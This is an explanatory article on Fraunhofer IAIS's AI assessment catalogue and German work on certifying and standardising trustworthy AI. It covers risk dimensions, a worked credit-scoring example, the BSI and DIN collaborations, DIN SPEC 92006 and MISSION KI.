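# Fraunhofer IAIS and its AI assessment catalogue and certification work

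## What is Fraunhofer IAIS, and why did it begin to assess AI systems?

The Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (Fraunhofer IAIS) is a German institute for applied research in artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning. Its main site is Schloss Birlinghoven in Sankt Augustin, near Bonn. Since 2019, researchers there have worked on ways to test whether an AI system is trustworthy enough for the job it does. Their main product is the AI assessment catalogue (KI-Prüfkatalog), a guide of more than 160 pages for developers and assessors. It appeared in German in July 2021 and in English in early 2023. The institute also leads ZERTIFIZIERTE KI ("Certified AI"), a project that develops AI tests with the German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the German Institute for Standardization (DIN).

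### The institute and its people

The institute is legally part of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a nonprofit association for applied research based in Munich, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Imprint*. The association had 76 institutes and research facilities and more than 30,000 staff in 2022, according to the press release *Ausgezeichnet* (Fraunhofer IAIS, 2022). The institute had around 350 staff, further sites in Dresden and Heilbronn, and clients in finance, health care, manufacturing, media, retail and the public sector, according to its July 2026 profile (Fraunhofer IAIS, 2026).

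Fraunhofer IAIS has close academic ties to the University of Bonn, with which it shares research, teaching and some senior staff. According to its *About us* page, it is also one of four leading partners in the Lamarr Institute for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence, a research centre that the federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia fund permanently. It also runs KI.NRW, the state's AI competence platform, which is meant to bring research into local companies. The certification work began under KI.NRW.

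In May 2026, the institute's *Organization* page listed Stefan Wrobel as director and Dirk Hecker as deputy director. Hecker is also professor of data analytics at the University of Siegen and helped start KI.NRW. Maximilian Poretschkin heads AI Assurance and Assessments, one of the institute's six departments. He trained as a physicist and earlier led the institute's team for AI assurance and certification. He has also chaired the working group on testing and certification for DIN's roadmap, which sets out what AI standards Germany needs.

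Wrobel studied computer science in Bonn and at the Georgia Institute of Technology in Atlanta, earned his doctorate in Dortmund and held a chair in Magdeburg. He came to his present double post in Bonn and Sankt Augustin in 2002, according to the Lamarr Institute's *Prof. Dr. Stefan Wrobel* page. He co-directs the Lamarr Institute and is executive director of the Bonn-Aachen International Center for Information Technology. He researches machine learning and data mining, lately "hybrid" systems that combine learned models with formalised knowledge and human expertise. The German Informatics Society made him a fellow in 2022, and the North Rhine-Westphalian Academy of Sciences, Humanities and the Arts admitted him in May 2024. His documented work on the catalogue began with the 2019 white paper that prepared for it, which he co-wrote. He also co-signed the foreword that promised the catalogue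 and later presented its method in public.

Wrobel made his fullest argument for testing AI in a December 2022 talk, *Assessing AI Trustworthiness* (Wrobel, 2022). He gave companies three reasons to care: a system has to deliver business value reliably, meet society's expectations and comply with the law. He illustrated the first with a Google system that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal images. In the laboratory its accuracy was above 90 percent, about the level of human experts. But when 11 clinics in Thailand used it over eight months, it rejected more than a fifth of the images because the scans were poor, staff had to retake pictures or look after the patients concerned, and cloud processing caused long delays. The example is a good one because testing the model alone would not have revealed these problems.

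He had weaker evidence for his claim that distrust holds AI back. It came from a consultancy's survey of 1,005 managers in 14 countries, in which lack of trust was among the three most common obstacles to deploying AI. But the survey was about AI and climate, and a test would not remove the other two obstacles, a shortage of expertise and a shortage of products. The survey also does not show whether a certificate would have changed anyone's mind.

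Wrobel later put more weight on cost. When Fraunhofer IAIS (2025) announced Poretschkin's department in February 2025, it quoted Wrobel as saying that companies want quality assurance that is technically solid, safe in regulatory terms and economically efficient, for both classical systems and generative AI. On national policy, he advocates using AI. In October 2025, the Lamarr Institute reported in its *Highlights* that he had commented on the Hightech Agenda, the federal government's innovation programme, stressing AI's key role in it and the need for access and cooperation.

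In the same 2022 talk, Wrobel presented four lines of the institute's work on trustworthy AI: developing systems, reducing their risks, assessing them, and helping to design the standards for such assessments. This mix gives the institute practical knowledge that an organization that only tests AI would lack. It also gives the institute a commercial interest in a market for AI tests, so its statements about the need for such tests call for some caution.

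### Why ordinary testing was not enough

Programmers write conventional software as explicit rules, usually in modules, so a tester can check each module separately and combine the results into a judgement on the whole program. In machine learning, an algorithm sets the model's internal parameters from example data, and nobody writes the resulting behaviour down as rules. Poretschkin explains in *How can the trustworthiness and transparency of AI systems be guaranteed?* that a tester can usually examine a neural network only as a whole, and that when the possible inputs are practically unlimited, it is very hard to know how many of them a test has covered.

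In the 2019 white paper *Vertrauenswürdiger Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz* ("Trustworthy Use of Artificial Intelligence"), Cremers, Englander and colleagues add that in general nobody can even find a formula that specifies which inputs are admissible. Their example is a traffic-sign recogniser that gave completely wrong results when someone put inconspicuous stickers on the signs. The remaining option is statistical testing, which means running the model on separate data and measuring how often it errs. The result is informative only if the test data, the training data and the data met in real use have the same distribution.

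An AI system can score well on a test for the wrong reasons. Cremers and colleagues describe an image classifier that had learned to recognise horses by a watermark in the pictures rather than by the animals' shape. An evaluator who checked only its accuracy on similar pictures would have passed it. Researchers found the fault by using a separate "explanation model", which identifies the parts of an input that led to a given output.

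A test result may also lose its validity over time. Some systems keep learning after release. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, picked up racist remarks from its users within a day, and Microsoft withdrew it. A model that stays fixed can also go wrong if its surroundings change and the incoming data no longer resemble the training data. Poretschkin therefore concluded that AI needs procedures for continuous testing during operation. Mathematicians can prove limits on a model's output for certain network designs and restricted inputs, but Poretschkin, who wrote while the EU's AI law was still a draft, considered that approach impractical for many applications.

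Assessors also lacked definite requirements to test AI systems against. In April 2019, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. Cremers and colleagues used these as a starting point but found them mainly general. In their view, the guidelines left out the law, especially the details of national legal systems, and gave no ethical requirements concrete enough for certification. On its *AI Assessment Catalog* page, Fraunhofer IAIS repeats this criticism and extends it to the German government's Data Ethics Commission.

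Requirements that examiners could check were missing. For example, two honest examiners could disagree about whether a hypothetical bank's lending model satisfies the principle "treat applicants fairly." Either of them could check the requirement "among applicants who would repay, approval rates for men and women differ by no more than three percentage points on this test set," although someone would still have to justify the measure and the three points. The criticism is reasonable but limited. According to Wrobel's talk, the institute had itself collaborated on the European guidelines, and the expert group also drew up its own assessment list.

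### What the terms mean

Four terms recur in this field, and people often use them loosely. The bank's lending model can serve for all of them.

An *assessment* is a structured examination of an AI application against stated criteria. The bank can have its own developers do it or hire someone from outside. *Certification* is a formal statement by an independent body that a product, process or organisation meets a stated set of requirements. The bank can have its model assessed without getting a certificate, for example if the report is critical.

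*Conformity assessment* is a legal procedure in which a provider shows that a product meets the requirements of a law, here the EU AI Act. A *harmonised standard*, which is a European standard requested by the European Commission, makes this easier. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, authorities presume that a product that follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. This is called the *presumption of conformity*. A voluntary certificate does not have this effect merely because a respected institute backs it.

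Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, which Wrobel summarised from the draft in 2022, require providers of high-risk systems to have risk management, sound data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must also carry out a conformity assessment, register the system in a database and issue a declaration of conformity.

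Examiners can also choose between a process test and a product test. A process test examines how a company develops and operates its AI, on the assumption that good processes lead to good systems. That assumption is plausible, but a well-run development team could still have shipped the horse classifier. A product test examines one application, either by checking its functions or by showing through a risk analysis that the company has reduced the important risks far enough. Poretschkin takes both kinds of test from IT security, where they have a longer history, and classes the catalogue as a product test.

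### The 2019 announcement and white paper

The state cabinet of North Rhine-Westphalia set up KI.NRW at the end of 2018, and a seal of quality for trustworthy AI was part of the plan from the start. On 22 May 2019, on the occasion of the German IT Security Congress in Bonn, Fraunhofer IAIS and the BSI announced plans to develop a catalogue of concrete quality and security standards that technical inspection organisations could use to judge AI applications. The press release, *Kompetenzplattform KI.NRW entwickelt mit Beteiligung des BSI einen Prüfkatalog* (2019), gives early 2020 as the catalogue's planned publication date.

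The BSI brought long experience in writing and recognising test standards for IT security. Fraunhofer IAIS, which then had about 280 people, led a consortium that also included the legal scholar Frauke Rostalski of the University of Cologne and the philosopher Markus Gabriel of the University of Bonn. The motives were partly economic. Andreas Pinkwart, the state's economics minister, said that certification would secure the quality mark "KI Made in Germany" and promote competition between providers. Applied research of this kind also has to attract funding. At the time, commissions from industry and publicly funded projects brought in about 70 percent of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's €2.2 billion in contract research.

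The white paper followed later in 2019. Nine of its thirteen authors came from Fraunhofer IAIS, three from Bonn and one, Rostalski, from Cologne. Poretschkin, Rostalski and Jan Voosholz of the University of Bonn led the project. Cremers and colleagues aimed to prepare a certification that accredited examiners could carry out in practice. It would cover responsible use as well as technical reliability.

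They first had to define what an examiner would assess. They call the learned model and its computing procedures the AI component. Other software passes inputs to the model, processes its results and should catch its failures. Together, the AI component and this software make up the AI application, which the certificate would cover. The application can be part of a larger system. Pedestrian recognition, for instance, can be part of a self-driving car, a drone or a site surveillance system. An examiner therefore has to define the application's boundaries within the larger system before assessing it.

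They also limited the ethical side of the task, leaving out whether machines could have rights or whether anyone should build a general intelligence, because neither question bears on certifying a particular product. They rejected the idea of programming a complete moral system into a machine, since ethics stays open to change and people do not agree on which system is correct. An examiner can instead ask whether a given use is permissible and under what conditions. The German trials of person recognition at Berlin's Südkreuz station show how this differs from asking whether a system works well. Critics judged the results too error-prone, and engineers may well fix that, but the question of whether the law allows such surveillance would remain even if the system worked perfectly.

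For applications that pass this first check, Cremers and colleagues named six areas to audit: fairness, transparency, autonomy and control, data protection, security, and reliability. They derived the areas from existing ethical and legal principles, such as equal treatment, and divided them so that, as far as possible, a different kind of specialist could examine each one. Security, which covers the usual operational safety of a technical system, is therefore separate from reliability, which covers the special difficulties of testing complex models such as deep neural networks.

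The areas can conflict, and no general ranking determines how much of one to give up for another. The lawyers contributed the principle of proportionality, which courts use to weigh competing interests in individual cases. Examiners can use it to reason about a conflict, though two examiners may still reach different conclusions. The law might also demand something that engineers cannot deliver, such as complete transparency, and someone then has to decide whether the application is permissible anyway.

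The scheme was still far from a usable test. Its guiding questions, such as whether the AI treats everyone affected fairly, are hardly easier to measure than the European guidelines that the authors had found too general. They left the criteria to the catalogue, which they were already working on. It came out in July 2021, about a year and a half later than planned.

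## How does the catalogue decide whether an AI application is trustworthy?

An assessment under the catalogue has two phases. In the first, the developer works out what could go wrong with an AI application in its particular use and sets targets that would keep those risks low enough. In the second, the developer collects evidence that the application meets the targets. The result is a *safeguarding argument*, a documented case that an assessor checks for plausibility, completeness and appropriateness. An assessor who wants more certainty can run new tests instead of relying on the developer's.

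### What the assessor judges

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023), the catalogue's English edition, keeps the white paper's distinction between AI component and AI application but defines both more closely. The component consists of the *model*, which is the mathematical object that training produces, and the steps that prepare its inputs and process its outputs. The *embedding* is the conventional software and technical parts around the component, including the interface and any monitoring. The assessor judges the function that the component and embedding perform together in a given context of use.

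At the hypothetical bank, the model calculates how likely an applicant is to repay. The AI component also converts income figures to a standard format beforehand and turns the probability into a score afterwards. The embedding fetches the applicant's data, blocks incomplete forms and passes on the decision. The application is credit scoring for this bank's customers. If the bank sold the model to a landlord to screen tenants, that would be a different application with different risks, and the bank's assessment would not cover it.

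The application's function also largely determines which parts of a larger product belong to it. For example, a pedestrian detection application in a self-driving car includes the software that checks the detector's outputs for consistency, but not the route planner.

### Six dimensions, 19 risk areas

Poretschkin and colleagues sort the risks into six dimensions of trustworthiness, which are based on the white paper's six audit areas. They divide the dimensions into 19 risk areas, each grouping risks that similar measures can reduce.

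| Dimension and code | Risk areas |
|---|---|
| Fairness (FN) | Fairness; control of dynamics |
| Autonomy and control (AC) | Division of tasks between people and the application; information and empowerment of users and affected persons |
| Transparency (TR) | Transparency for users and affected persons; transparency for experts; auditability; control of dynamics |
| Reliability (RE) | Standard cases; robustness; intercepting errors at model level; uncertainty estimation; control of dynamics |
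| Safety and security (S) | Functional safety; integrity and availability; control of dynamics |
| Data protection (DP) | Personal data; business-relevant information; control of dynamics |

Every criterion and measure has an identifier built from these codes. The German original, *Leitfaden zur Gestaltung vertrauenswürdiger Künstlicher Intelligenz*, uses different codes, where reliability is VE, for *Verlässlichkeit*, and RE stands for one of its risk areas.

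The catalogue divides reliability into several aspects, which a pedestrian detector can illustrate. An ordinary street scene is a standard case. Robustness covers the same scene with sensor noise, or with a pedestrian half hidden by a parked car, because the detector should still get it right. The detector isn't expected to process a picture from a lens covered in mud, so the system should identify and intercept it. Uncertainty estimation concerns whether the detector's stated confidence is realistic.

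"Control of dynamics" covers faults that arise after release, and it is a risk area in every dimension except autonomy and control. A model can pick up faults by continuing to learn (*model drift*), or they can arise because its surroundings change (*concept drift*), for example when a new law forbids insurers to set prices by sex. For these risk areas, an assessor mainly considers whether the planned monitoring would be sufficient. An application can therefore pass before it goes into operation, and only a later assessment would show whether anyone does the monitoring.

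### From risks to targets

The procedure begins with an *AI profile*, a short description of the application for an outside assessor. It covers what the application does, its inputs and outputs, how much people supervise it, whether it keeps learning and where it should not be used.

The developer then rates the *protection requirement* of each dimension as low, medium or high, according to the damage a failure could cause. Poretschkin and colleagues took this step from IT-Grundschutz, the BSI's method for baseline IT security. For fairness, their examples include visa decisions and automated lending (high), speech recognition (medium) and predicting machine failures (low).

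A low rating ends work on that dimension. A factory therefore does not have to write a fairness analysis for its machines, but the rating is one of the most consequential judgements in the procedure. Another example of a low fairness requirement is personalised advertising, which is questionable. By the catalogue's definition, the requirement is low only if the application processes no personal data about characteristics such as age or gender and does not affect what people can do. Advertising systems often use such data, and one that showed job advertisements mainly to men would affect women's prospects. A developer who followed the example would not examine that risk.

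Reliability is the one dimension that can never have a low rating. Poretschkin and colleagues argue that if wrong outputs did no appreciable damage, a system that generated random outputs could replace the application, and there would be no point in assessing it. Assessing the other dimensions is also meaningful only if the application works at least to some degree.

For each risk area in a dimension rated medium or high, the developer first lists the relevant risks, including any that the catalogue does not mention, and estimates the possible damage. The developer then sets *objectives*, which specify when the remaining risk is acceptable, and turns them into *criteria*. Where possible, a criterion consists of a metric and a *target interval*, the range of values that counts as success. The developer must justify both for the particular use. If an objective cannot be measured numerically,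 a qualitative criterion is enough.

### From evidence to a verdict

The second phase runs in the opposite direction, from individual measures to an overall judgement. A measure can apply to the data, the AI component, its embedding in the application or the application's operation. Some measures reduce a risk, and others test whether it is under control. The catalogue marks each measure with the evidence it needs: documentation ("Do"), a test report ("Te") or the description of a process ("Pr"). Monitoring the fairness of outputs in operation, for example, needs all three. Developers don't have to take every listed measure and can add their own, as long as the measures are sufficient together.

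At the end of each risk area, an overall assessment compares the results with the criteria and records every shortfall. A shortfall does not automatically mean failure. It goes into the summary of the dimension, which rates the *residual risks*, those that remain after all measures, as negligible, non-negligible but acceptable, or unacceptable. The final step, which has the identifier AT, applies this rule across all dimensions with a medium or high protection requirement:

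- If any dimension has unacceptable residual risks, the application must not be deemed trustworthy.
- If the residual risks are negligible in every dimension, the application is to be deemed trustworthy.
- If there are no unacceptable risks but some non-negligible ones, the application may still be judged trustworthy, provided that conflicts between dimensions make all of these risks practically unavoidable and that the developer has justified the priority chosen. Without a plausible case for this, it should not be classified as trustworthy.

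An application with a non-negligible risk fails unless a conflict with another dimension explains the risk, even if the dimension summary has called it "acceptable". Taken literally, this rule fails a diagnostic model that makes a worrying number of errors because nobody has better data, since that isn't a conflict with another dimension. The result therefore depends heavily on how assessors interpret "negligible", which has no numerical limit.

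Poretschkin and colleagues also want someone within the organisation to confirm the outcome and take responsibility for the residual risks.

### A worked example

The following figures are invented. The bank wants to assess its credit-scoring system, which decides on credit applications automatically. It rates the protection requirement for fairness (FN-P) as high, in line with the catalogue's example of automated lending. The catalogue's examples also put lending decisions in the high category for reliability (RE-P).

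In the fairness risk area, the bank identifies women as a group that the system might disadvantage (FN-R-FN-RI-01) and decides that an applicant's sex should make no difference to the outcome (FN-R-FN-RI-02). It measures fairness by the gap between the acceptance rates of men and women, which it limits to 5 percentage points (FN-R-FN-CR-01). For reliability in standard cases, it sets a minimum accuracy of 85% (RE-R-SC-CR-01).

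The system accepts 60% of men and 48% of women in the test data, and its accuracy is 86%. It meets the reliability target, but the 12-point gap is far too large. The bank therefore turns to FN-R-FN-ME-02, fair data pre-processing, and picks *reweighing*, one of the methods listed there. Men in the bank's records repaid more often than women. Reweighing gives more weight in training to the records of women who repaid and men who defaulted, and less to those of men who repaid and women who defaulted, so that sex and repayment are no longer correlated in the weighted data. The bank retrains the model and tests it again. The gap is now 4 points, but accuracy has fallen to 84%.

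The overall assessment for fairness (FN-R-FN-OA) can now show that the system meets this criterion. The one for reliability (RE-R-SC-OA) must show that the system misses its target by one percentage point, which means 100 more wrong decisions in every 10,000 than the target allows. If the fairness summary (FN-S) and all the others except reliability show only negligible risks, the verdict depends on how this shortfall is rated in the reliability summary.

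The system fails if the risk is rated unacceptable and passes with no further argument if it is rated negligible. If the rating is "non-negligible but acceptable", the bank has to show under AT that it could not reach both targets at once. It needs to have tried other approaches, such as changing the loss function that steers training (FN-R-FN-ME-03) or correcting the model's results after training (FN-R-FN-ME-04). If one of these brought the gap down to 4 points at 85% accuracy, the shortfall was avoidable and the system as it stands should not pass. If none did, the bank still has to explain why it put fairness first. The protection requirements do little to justify that choice, because both are high.

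The choice of metric matters even more than the choice of rating. Suppose 60 of every 100 men in the test data would repay, and the original system accepts 53 of them, along with 7 who would default. Of every 100 women, 44 would repay, and it accepts 39 of them, along with 9 who would default. The acceptance rates are still 60% and 48%, and the accuracy is still 86%. But among applicants who would repay, the system accepts 88.3% of men and 88.6% of women. Equal opportunity, which compares these two rates, is also on the catalogue's list of 19 fairness definitions. If the bank had chosen it, the original system would have met both targets without reweighing.

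### Who sets the bar?

Poretschkin and colleagues deliberately left out universal thresholds because they wanted the catalogue to work for all kinds of applications, and a minimum that suits one would be too low or too restrictive for another. They give an example from the German standardisation roadmap for AI involving the BLEU score, which compares a machine translation with a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. The roadmap recommends a minimum of 35 for social media posts and 45 for medical letters.

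This is a good argument against one threshold for every use, but a weaker one against thresholds for particular uses, since the roadmap recommends two. A threshold would not be enough on its own. A translated medical letter could score above 45 and still get a dosage wrong, and Poretschkin and colleagues sensibly advise developers to consider as many performance metrics as possible. But without any outside figure, an assessor who thinks the bank's 5 points are too generous can only challenge the bank's justification.

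Researchers in Graz applied the catalogue in two trials to a system that recognises emotions in faces for RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2025) describes the first trial. The researchers rated transparency and safety as low and the other four dimensions as medium, but examined only fairness and reliability. The system did not pass. Its reliability needed better documentation and robustness tests, and the researchers found that the original developers had not set clear metrics or target groups for fairness.

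For the second trial, described in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt the system so that they could improve it. The rebuilt version classified about 54% of validation images correctly across four emotions, but its confidence in its answers was only about 27%, barely above the 25% of a random guess. The researchers discovered this only through technical testing, because it could not be seen from accuracy figures alone. They warn that the catalogue relies mainly on documentation. After they changed the model and added better-labelled data, accuracy rose to 68.19% and confidence to 78.7%, and they concluded that the system met the requirements for both dimensions.

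That conclusion is open to question. The catalogue sets no minimum accuracy for emotion recognition, so the researchers chose the 60% threshold themselves. Accuracy was 45.61% for people aged 70 or over, compared with more than 68% for younger people. Autischer and colleagues did not fix this gap because they could not find more training data and older people were not the installation's main audience. They accept that it would have to be fixed before the system was used elsewhere. But the catalogue lists age as a typical ground for discrimination, and a stricter assessor could well have called the remaining risk non-negligible. The system would then have failed under the final rule, because the risk came from a lack of data and not from a conflict between dimensions. The researchers were also assessing their own work. They could not have reached an overall verdict in any case, because they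 left out two dimensions that they had rated medium.

The BSI's *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* leaves customers to read an audit report and decide whether an AI service is secure enough for their purposes. Published in February 2021, five months before the German edition of the Fraunhofer catalogue, it extends C5, the office's general criteria for secure cloud computing, and sets a baseline level of security for AI services that independent auditors can check. According to BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, using AIC4 is voluntary, there is no certification procedure, and the BSI does not review the audit reports. AIC4 considers bias only where it affects information security, because the BSI has no mandate to judge ethical questions. The bank could therefore not have used an AIC4 report to find out whether a gap of 12 points was fair.

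Poretschkin and colleagues criticise AIC4 for not specifying what a system has to achieve on AI-specific risks and for giving no guidance on how to check it. The Fraunhofer catalogue offers far more guidance, but it also leaves the required level open. Its advantage is that the developer has to state and justify a level, and the assessment ends in a verdict. Criteria for a single industry may be easier to specify. According to *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*, a summary by the consultancy d-fine, the BSI has since published a test catalogue for AI in finance with almost 100 criteria, each with its own evaluation requirements and suitable test methods.

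### What the catalogue leaves out

Poretschkin and colleagues intended the catalogue to supplement existing tests, so they excluded what those tests already cover, such as code quality and hardware security. They also excluded safety and security risks that come from the embedding or that exist even when the AI works without error. This boundary is hard to draw in practice because the catalogue's functional safety risk area covers injuries that a badly designed embedding makes possible when the AI fails. The assessor and whoever tests the rest of the product would have to agree on who checks what.

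The catalogue also does not cover some wider questions about work and responsibility, such as whether an application makes someone's job less skilled, or who is responsible when nobody can attribute a decision to a particular person any more.

The catalogue's most serious gap for complex products is that it generally assumes an application has only one AI component, although an ensemble of models can count as a single model. An assessor can use it to examine several components one at a time, but it has no procedure for assessing how they interact. Suppose the bank adds a second model that reads income figures from scanned payslips. This model might misread foreign payslips slightly more often than German ones, and the scoring model might treat an unreadable income as a low one. Each model could meet its own targets while their combined errors led the bank to reject creditworthy immigrants.

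## What has the project with BSI and DIN contributed to German AI standards?

The catalogue leaves each developer to decide how well an AI application has to perform. Common standards could set some of these requirements, and Fraunhofer IAIS has tried to bring its test methods into such standards through the ZERTIFIZIERTE KI project. Institute staff helped lead work on Germany's 2022 roadmap for AI standards, and one of them co-wrote a specification for AI testing tools published in February 2026. Neither document has legal force under the EU AI Act.

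### The agreement and the project

On 24 November 2020, Wrobel and Arne Schönbohm, then president of the BSI, signed a cooperation agreement. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Künstliche Intelligenz sicher und vertrauenswürdig gestalten* (2020), the two organisations would jointly develop test procedures as a basis for technical standards and help establish product and process tests in industry. The announcement contains no promise that the BSI would certify AI applications itself or recognise certificates from others.

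ZERTIFIZIERTE KI was the first large project under the agreement. It began in March 2021 and was due to end in February 2026, but the partners now have until December 2026, according to DIN's *Certified AI*. The economics ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia funds it. DIN lists a funding code but not the amount.

Fraunhofer IAIS coordinates the project. The University of Bonn contributes chairs in computer science and philosophy, the University of Cologne a chair in criminal law and legal philosophy, and RWTH Aachen a chair in innovation, strategy and organisation. DIN is a full partner. The BSI, though prominent in the announcements, is an associated partner, as are about 25 organisations from fields such as telecommunications, finance, chemicals and trade.

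The BSI also develops AI tests outside the project, so a BSI test catalogue is not necessarily a result of ZERTIFIZIERTE KI. BSI's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a centre of excellence, founded in 2019, that coordinates the BSI's work on test criteria, methods and tools. Since mid-2019 the BSI has worked with the association of Germany's technical inspection agencies on requirements for AI in transport. It also runs a yearly workshop on auditing AI with that association and another Fraunhofer institute, the Heinrich Hertz Institute.

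DIN's main job is to run *user circles* with the other partners. In these groups, companies and other interested parties discuss the project's results and try them out on real cases. DIN then passes suitable results to standards committees, preferably European or international ones. In April 2024, DIN listed two circles, one on transparency in neural networks and one on foundation models, the large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The project's January 2024 white paper, *Vertrauenswürdige KI-Anwendungen mit Foundation-Modellen entwickeln* (Mock, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024), applies the catalogue's approach to applications built on foundation models.

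The circles are a sensible way to find out whether a test is practical, since companies know what data they have and what a test would cost them. They are less suited to judging whether it is strict enough, because some participants would have to pass it themselves.

### The roadmaps of 2020 and 2022

DIN and DKE, the German standards body for electrical and information technology, wrote both German standardisation roadmaps for AI on behalf of the federal economics ministry. Such roadmaps impose no requirements of their own.

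The first German standardization roadmap for AI appeared on 30 November 2020, six days after the BSI agreement. About 300 experts had worked on it since October 2019 under a steering group chaired by the computer scientist Wolfgang Wahlster. They called for a national programme named "Trusted AI", which would give Germany the chance to develop the world's first certification scheme for AI, according to DIN's *AI* (2020).

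More than 570 experts contributed to the second edition of DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which lists 116 standardisation needs and six general recommendations. The top priority is a cross-industry programme for conformity assessment and certification, with common criteria, evidence and test methods for AI products and systems and for how companies manage AI. DIN and DKE asked the federal government to fund an internationally recognised certification procedure, research into unsolved testing problems, and the time of experts who would turn the results into standards. They proposed that the national standards organisations and the BSI manage the programme together.

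Wrobel was one of the 17 members of the coordination group, which steered the second edition and agreed on its final recommendations with the heads of the working groups. Poretschkin led the working group on testing and certification with Daniel Loevenich of the BSI. Staff of the two organisations behind the 2020 agreement therefore led the work on a chapter that presents ZERTIFIZIERTE KI as an existing approach. The top recommendation is for funding with a focus on German certification projects already under way. Although these staff knew the subject well and hundreds of other people took part, the recommendation is not independent evidence that Germany needed such a programme.

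In the chapter, DIN and DKE summarise the catalogue's method, but the certification scheme they propose draws more on IT security testing. For a self-driving car, examiners would start with the dangers posed by the whole vehicle and turn these into requirements for its AI system, then for individual components such as the pedestrian detector. After testing the detector, they would trace the result back through the same steps to see what it meant for the car's safety. They would also choose how deeply to test from a series of assurance levels, each building on the one below.

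This approach starts from the whole system, so it could help with assessing several interacting AI components, for which the catalogue has no procedure. It does not yet solve the problem, because DIN and DKE say that combining test results still needs research. They also want to keep ethical questions out of conformity assessment and check only against laws and technical specifications. Under the catalogue, the hypothetical bank has to choose a measure of fairness and defend it, whereas an examiner under the proposed scheme would need a law or specification that already set the measure.

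In *Umsetzung der Handlungsbedarfe der zweiten Ausgabe der Deutschen Normungsroadmap KI* (April 2024), DIN reported that work on the roadmap had brought 247 AI experts into standardisation, 63 in standards committees and 184 in working groups such as user circles. As progress on the top recommendation, DIN listed only its joint AI committee with DKE and the draft of ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard for bodies that certify AI management systems. Such certification is based on a process test, whereas the harder part of the recommendation concerned tests of particular applications.

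The 2022 edition was still the point of reference in February 2026, when the specification for testing tools appeared.

### How one recommendation became a specification

Number 03-05 of the 116 needs is for criteria for AI testing tools. DIN and DKE argue that a test can be no more meaningful than the measurements behind it. Suppose the bank's fairness tool drops incomplete applications without warning, and most of these come from women whom the bank rejected. The tool might then report a gap of 4 percentage points between the acceptance rates of men and women when the true gap is 12, and the bank would pass its own test because of a software fault.

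DIN published a business plan for DIN SPEC 92006 in March 2024, and work began on 5 April. The specification came out in February 2026, a little over three years after the roadmap. A temporary consortium wrote and approved it, according to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, so it did not need the broad consensus that a full DIN standard requires.

The specification has nine requirements, which appear in the table of contents published by DIN (2026):

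- The tool's function must fulfil its objective, and the tool must work correctly and reliably.
- Its results must be traceable and reproducible, and it must have documentation.
- It must have protection against falsification and loss, and only authorised people may use it.

For the bank, reproducibility would mean that a second examiner using the same model, data and settings also finds a 12-point gap. Protection against falsification would make it harder to change the figure to 4 before the examiner sees it. Users should also be able to automate the tool, configure it for their purposes and combine it with other software, but these three properties are only recommendations.

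The specification also introduces "AI testing tool cards", which describe every tool under the same 13 headings. These include the type of test, the data needed, the dimension of trustworthiness tested and the access to the model that the tool needs. The access requirement can rule out a tool. For example, if the bank rents its scoring model as an online service, it cannot use a tool that has to read the model's internal parameters.

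DIN SPEC 92006 covers tools for evaluating properties such as robustness, cybersecurity, reliability and discrimination. It does not cover tools that check an AI system's documentation. This is a considerable limit for users of the catalogue, because many of its measures call for documents or process descriptions instead of test reports. The specification also leaves out tests of AI systems that matter for safety and health at work.

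DIN SPEC 92006 sets requirements for the tools used to test AI applications, not for the applications themselves. It therefore makes test results easier to trust but does not supply the thresholds that the catalogue leaves open.

*DIN SPEC 92006* (Kaharova, Komenda and colleagues, 2026) lists Poretschkin among its 25 authors. At least three of the others had roles in the work on the 2022 roadmap. Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug and Jackie Ma led working groups, and Taras Holoyad of the Federal Network Agency belonged to the expert group that supported the coordination group.

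Kaharova and colleagues cite the roadmap's need 03-05 as the origin of the specification, but their summary does not mention ZERTIFIZIERTE KI. The project and the specification are connected by their people and subject. Poretschkin co-led the group that identified the need, then co-wrote a project white paper on testing tools, Headecke, Mock and colleagues' *KI-Anwendungen systematisch prüfen und absichern*, and later helped to write the specification. It is fair to call the specification partly a result of the institute's work, but the size of the institute's contribution can't be judged from a list of 25 names.

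DIN's 2024 report also lists specifications on explainability, uncertainty in machine learning and fairness in finance. They help carry out the same roadmap, but that alone does not show that they resulted from ZERTIFIZIERTE KI.

### MISSION KI and AI below the high-risk threshold

Fraunhofer IAIS has a more clearly documented role in another set of test criteria, which came from a separate federal project called MISSION KI. The project is an initiative of acatech, Germany's national academy of science and engineering. The Federal Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation supports it with €32 million, according to VDE's *Prüfbare KI-Qualität* (2025). That sum covers the whole initiative, which includes work on the data economy as well as the test criteria.

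Fraunhofer IAIS developed a voluntary quality standard for AI systems below the AI Act's high-risk threshold with the German electrical and information technology association VDE, the consultancy PwC Germany, TÜV AI.Lab and the AI Quality & Testing Hub. The partners presented it on 26 November 2025. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) explains that the law requires little of such systems beyond transparency, so their providers have few official criteria to work with.

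The method resembles the catalogue's. It has six quality dimensions, and an analysis of protection needs determines which requirements matter most in a given use. The company then uses an online portal to check its system against criteria and measures. The final report shows how far the system meets the requirements and where the company could improve it. The resemblance suggests the catalogue had some influence, though VDE does not say which partner contributed what.

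When the work started in November 2023, the partners planned to develop a seal of quality, as the title of Fraunhofer IAIS's *Neu gegründete Initiative MISSION KI entwickelt Gütesiegel für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023) shows. Two years later they presented something less ambitious in this respect, a test that companies can carry out themselves. This is cheaper for a start-up, and VDE expects companies to show the results to investors and public buyers. However, when a buyer compares two such reports, each provider may have assessed its own system.

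### What the documents are worth in law

None of these German documents gives a provider the presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

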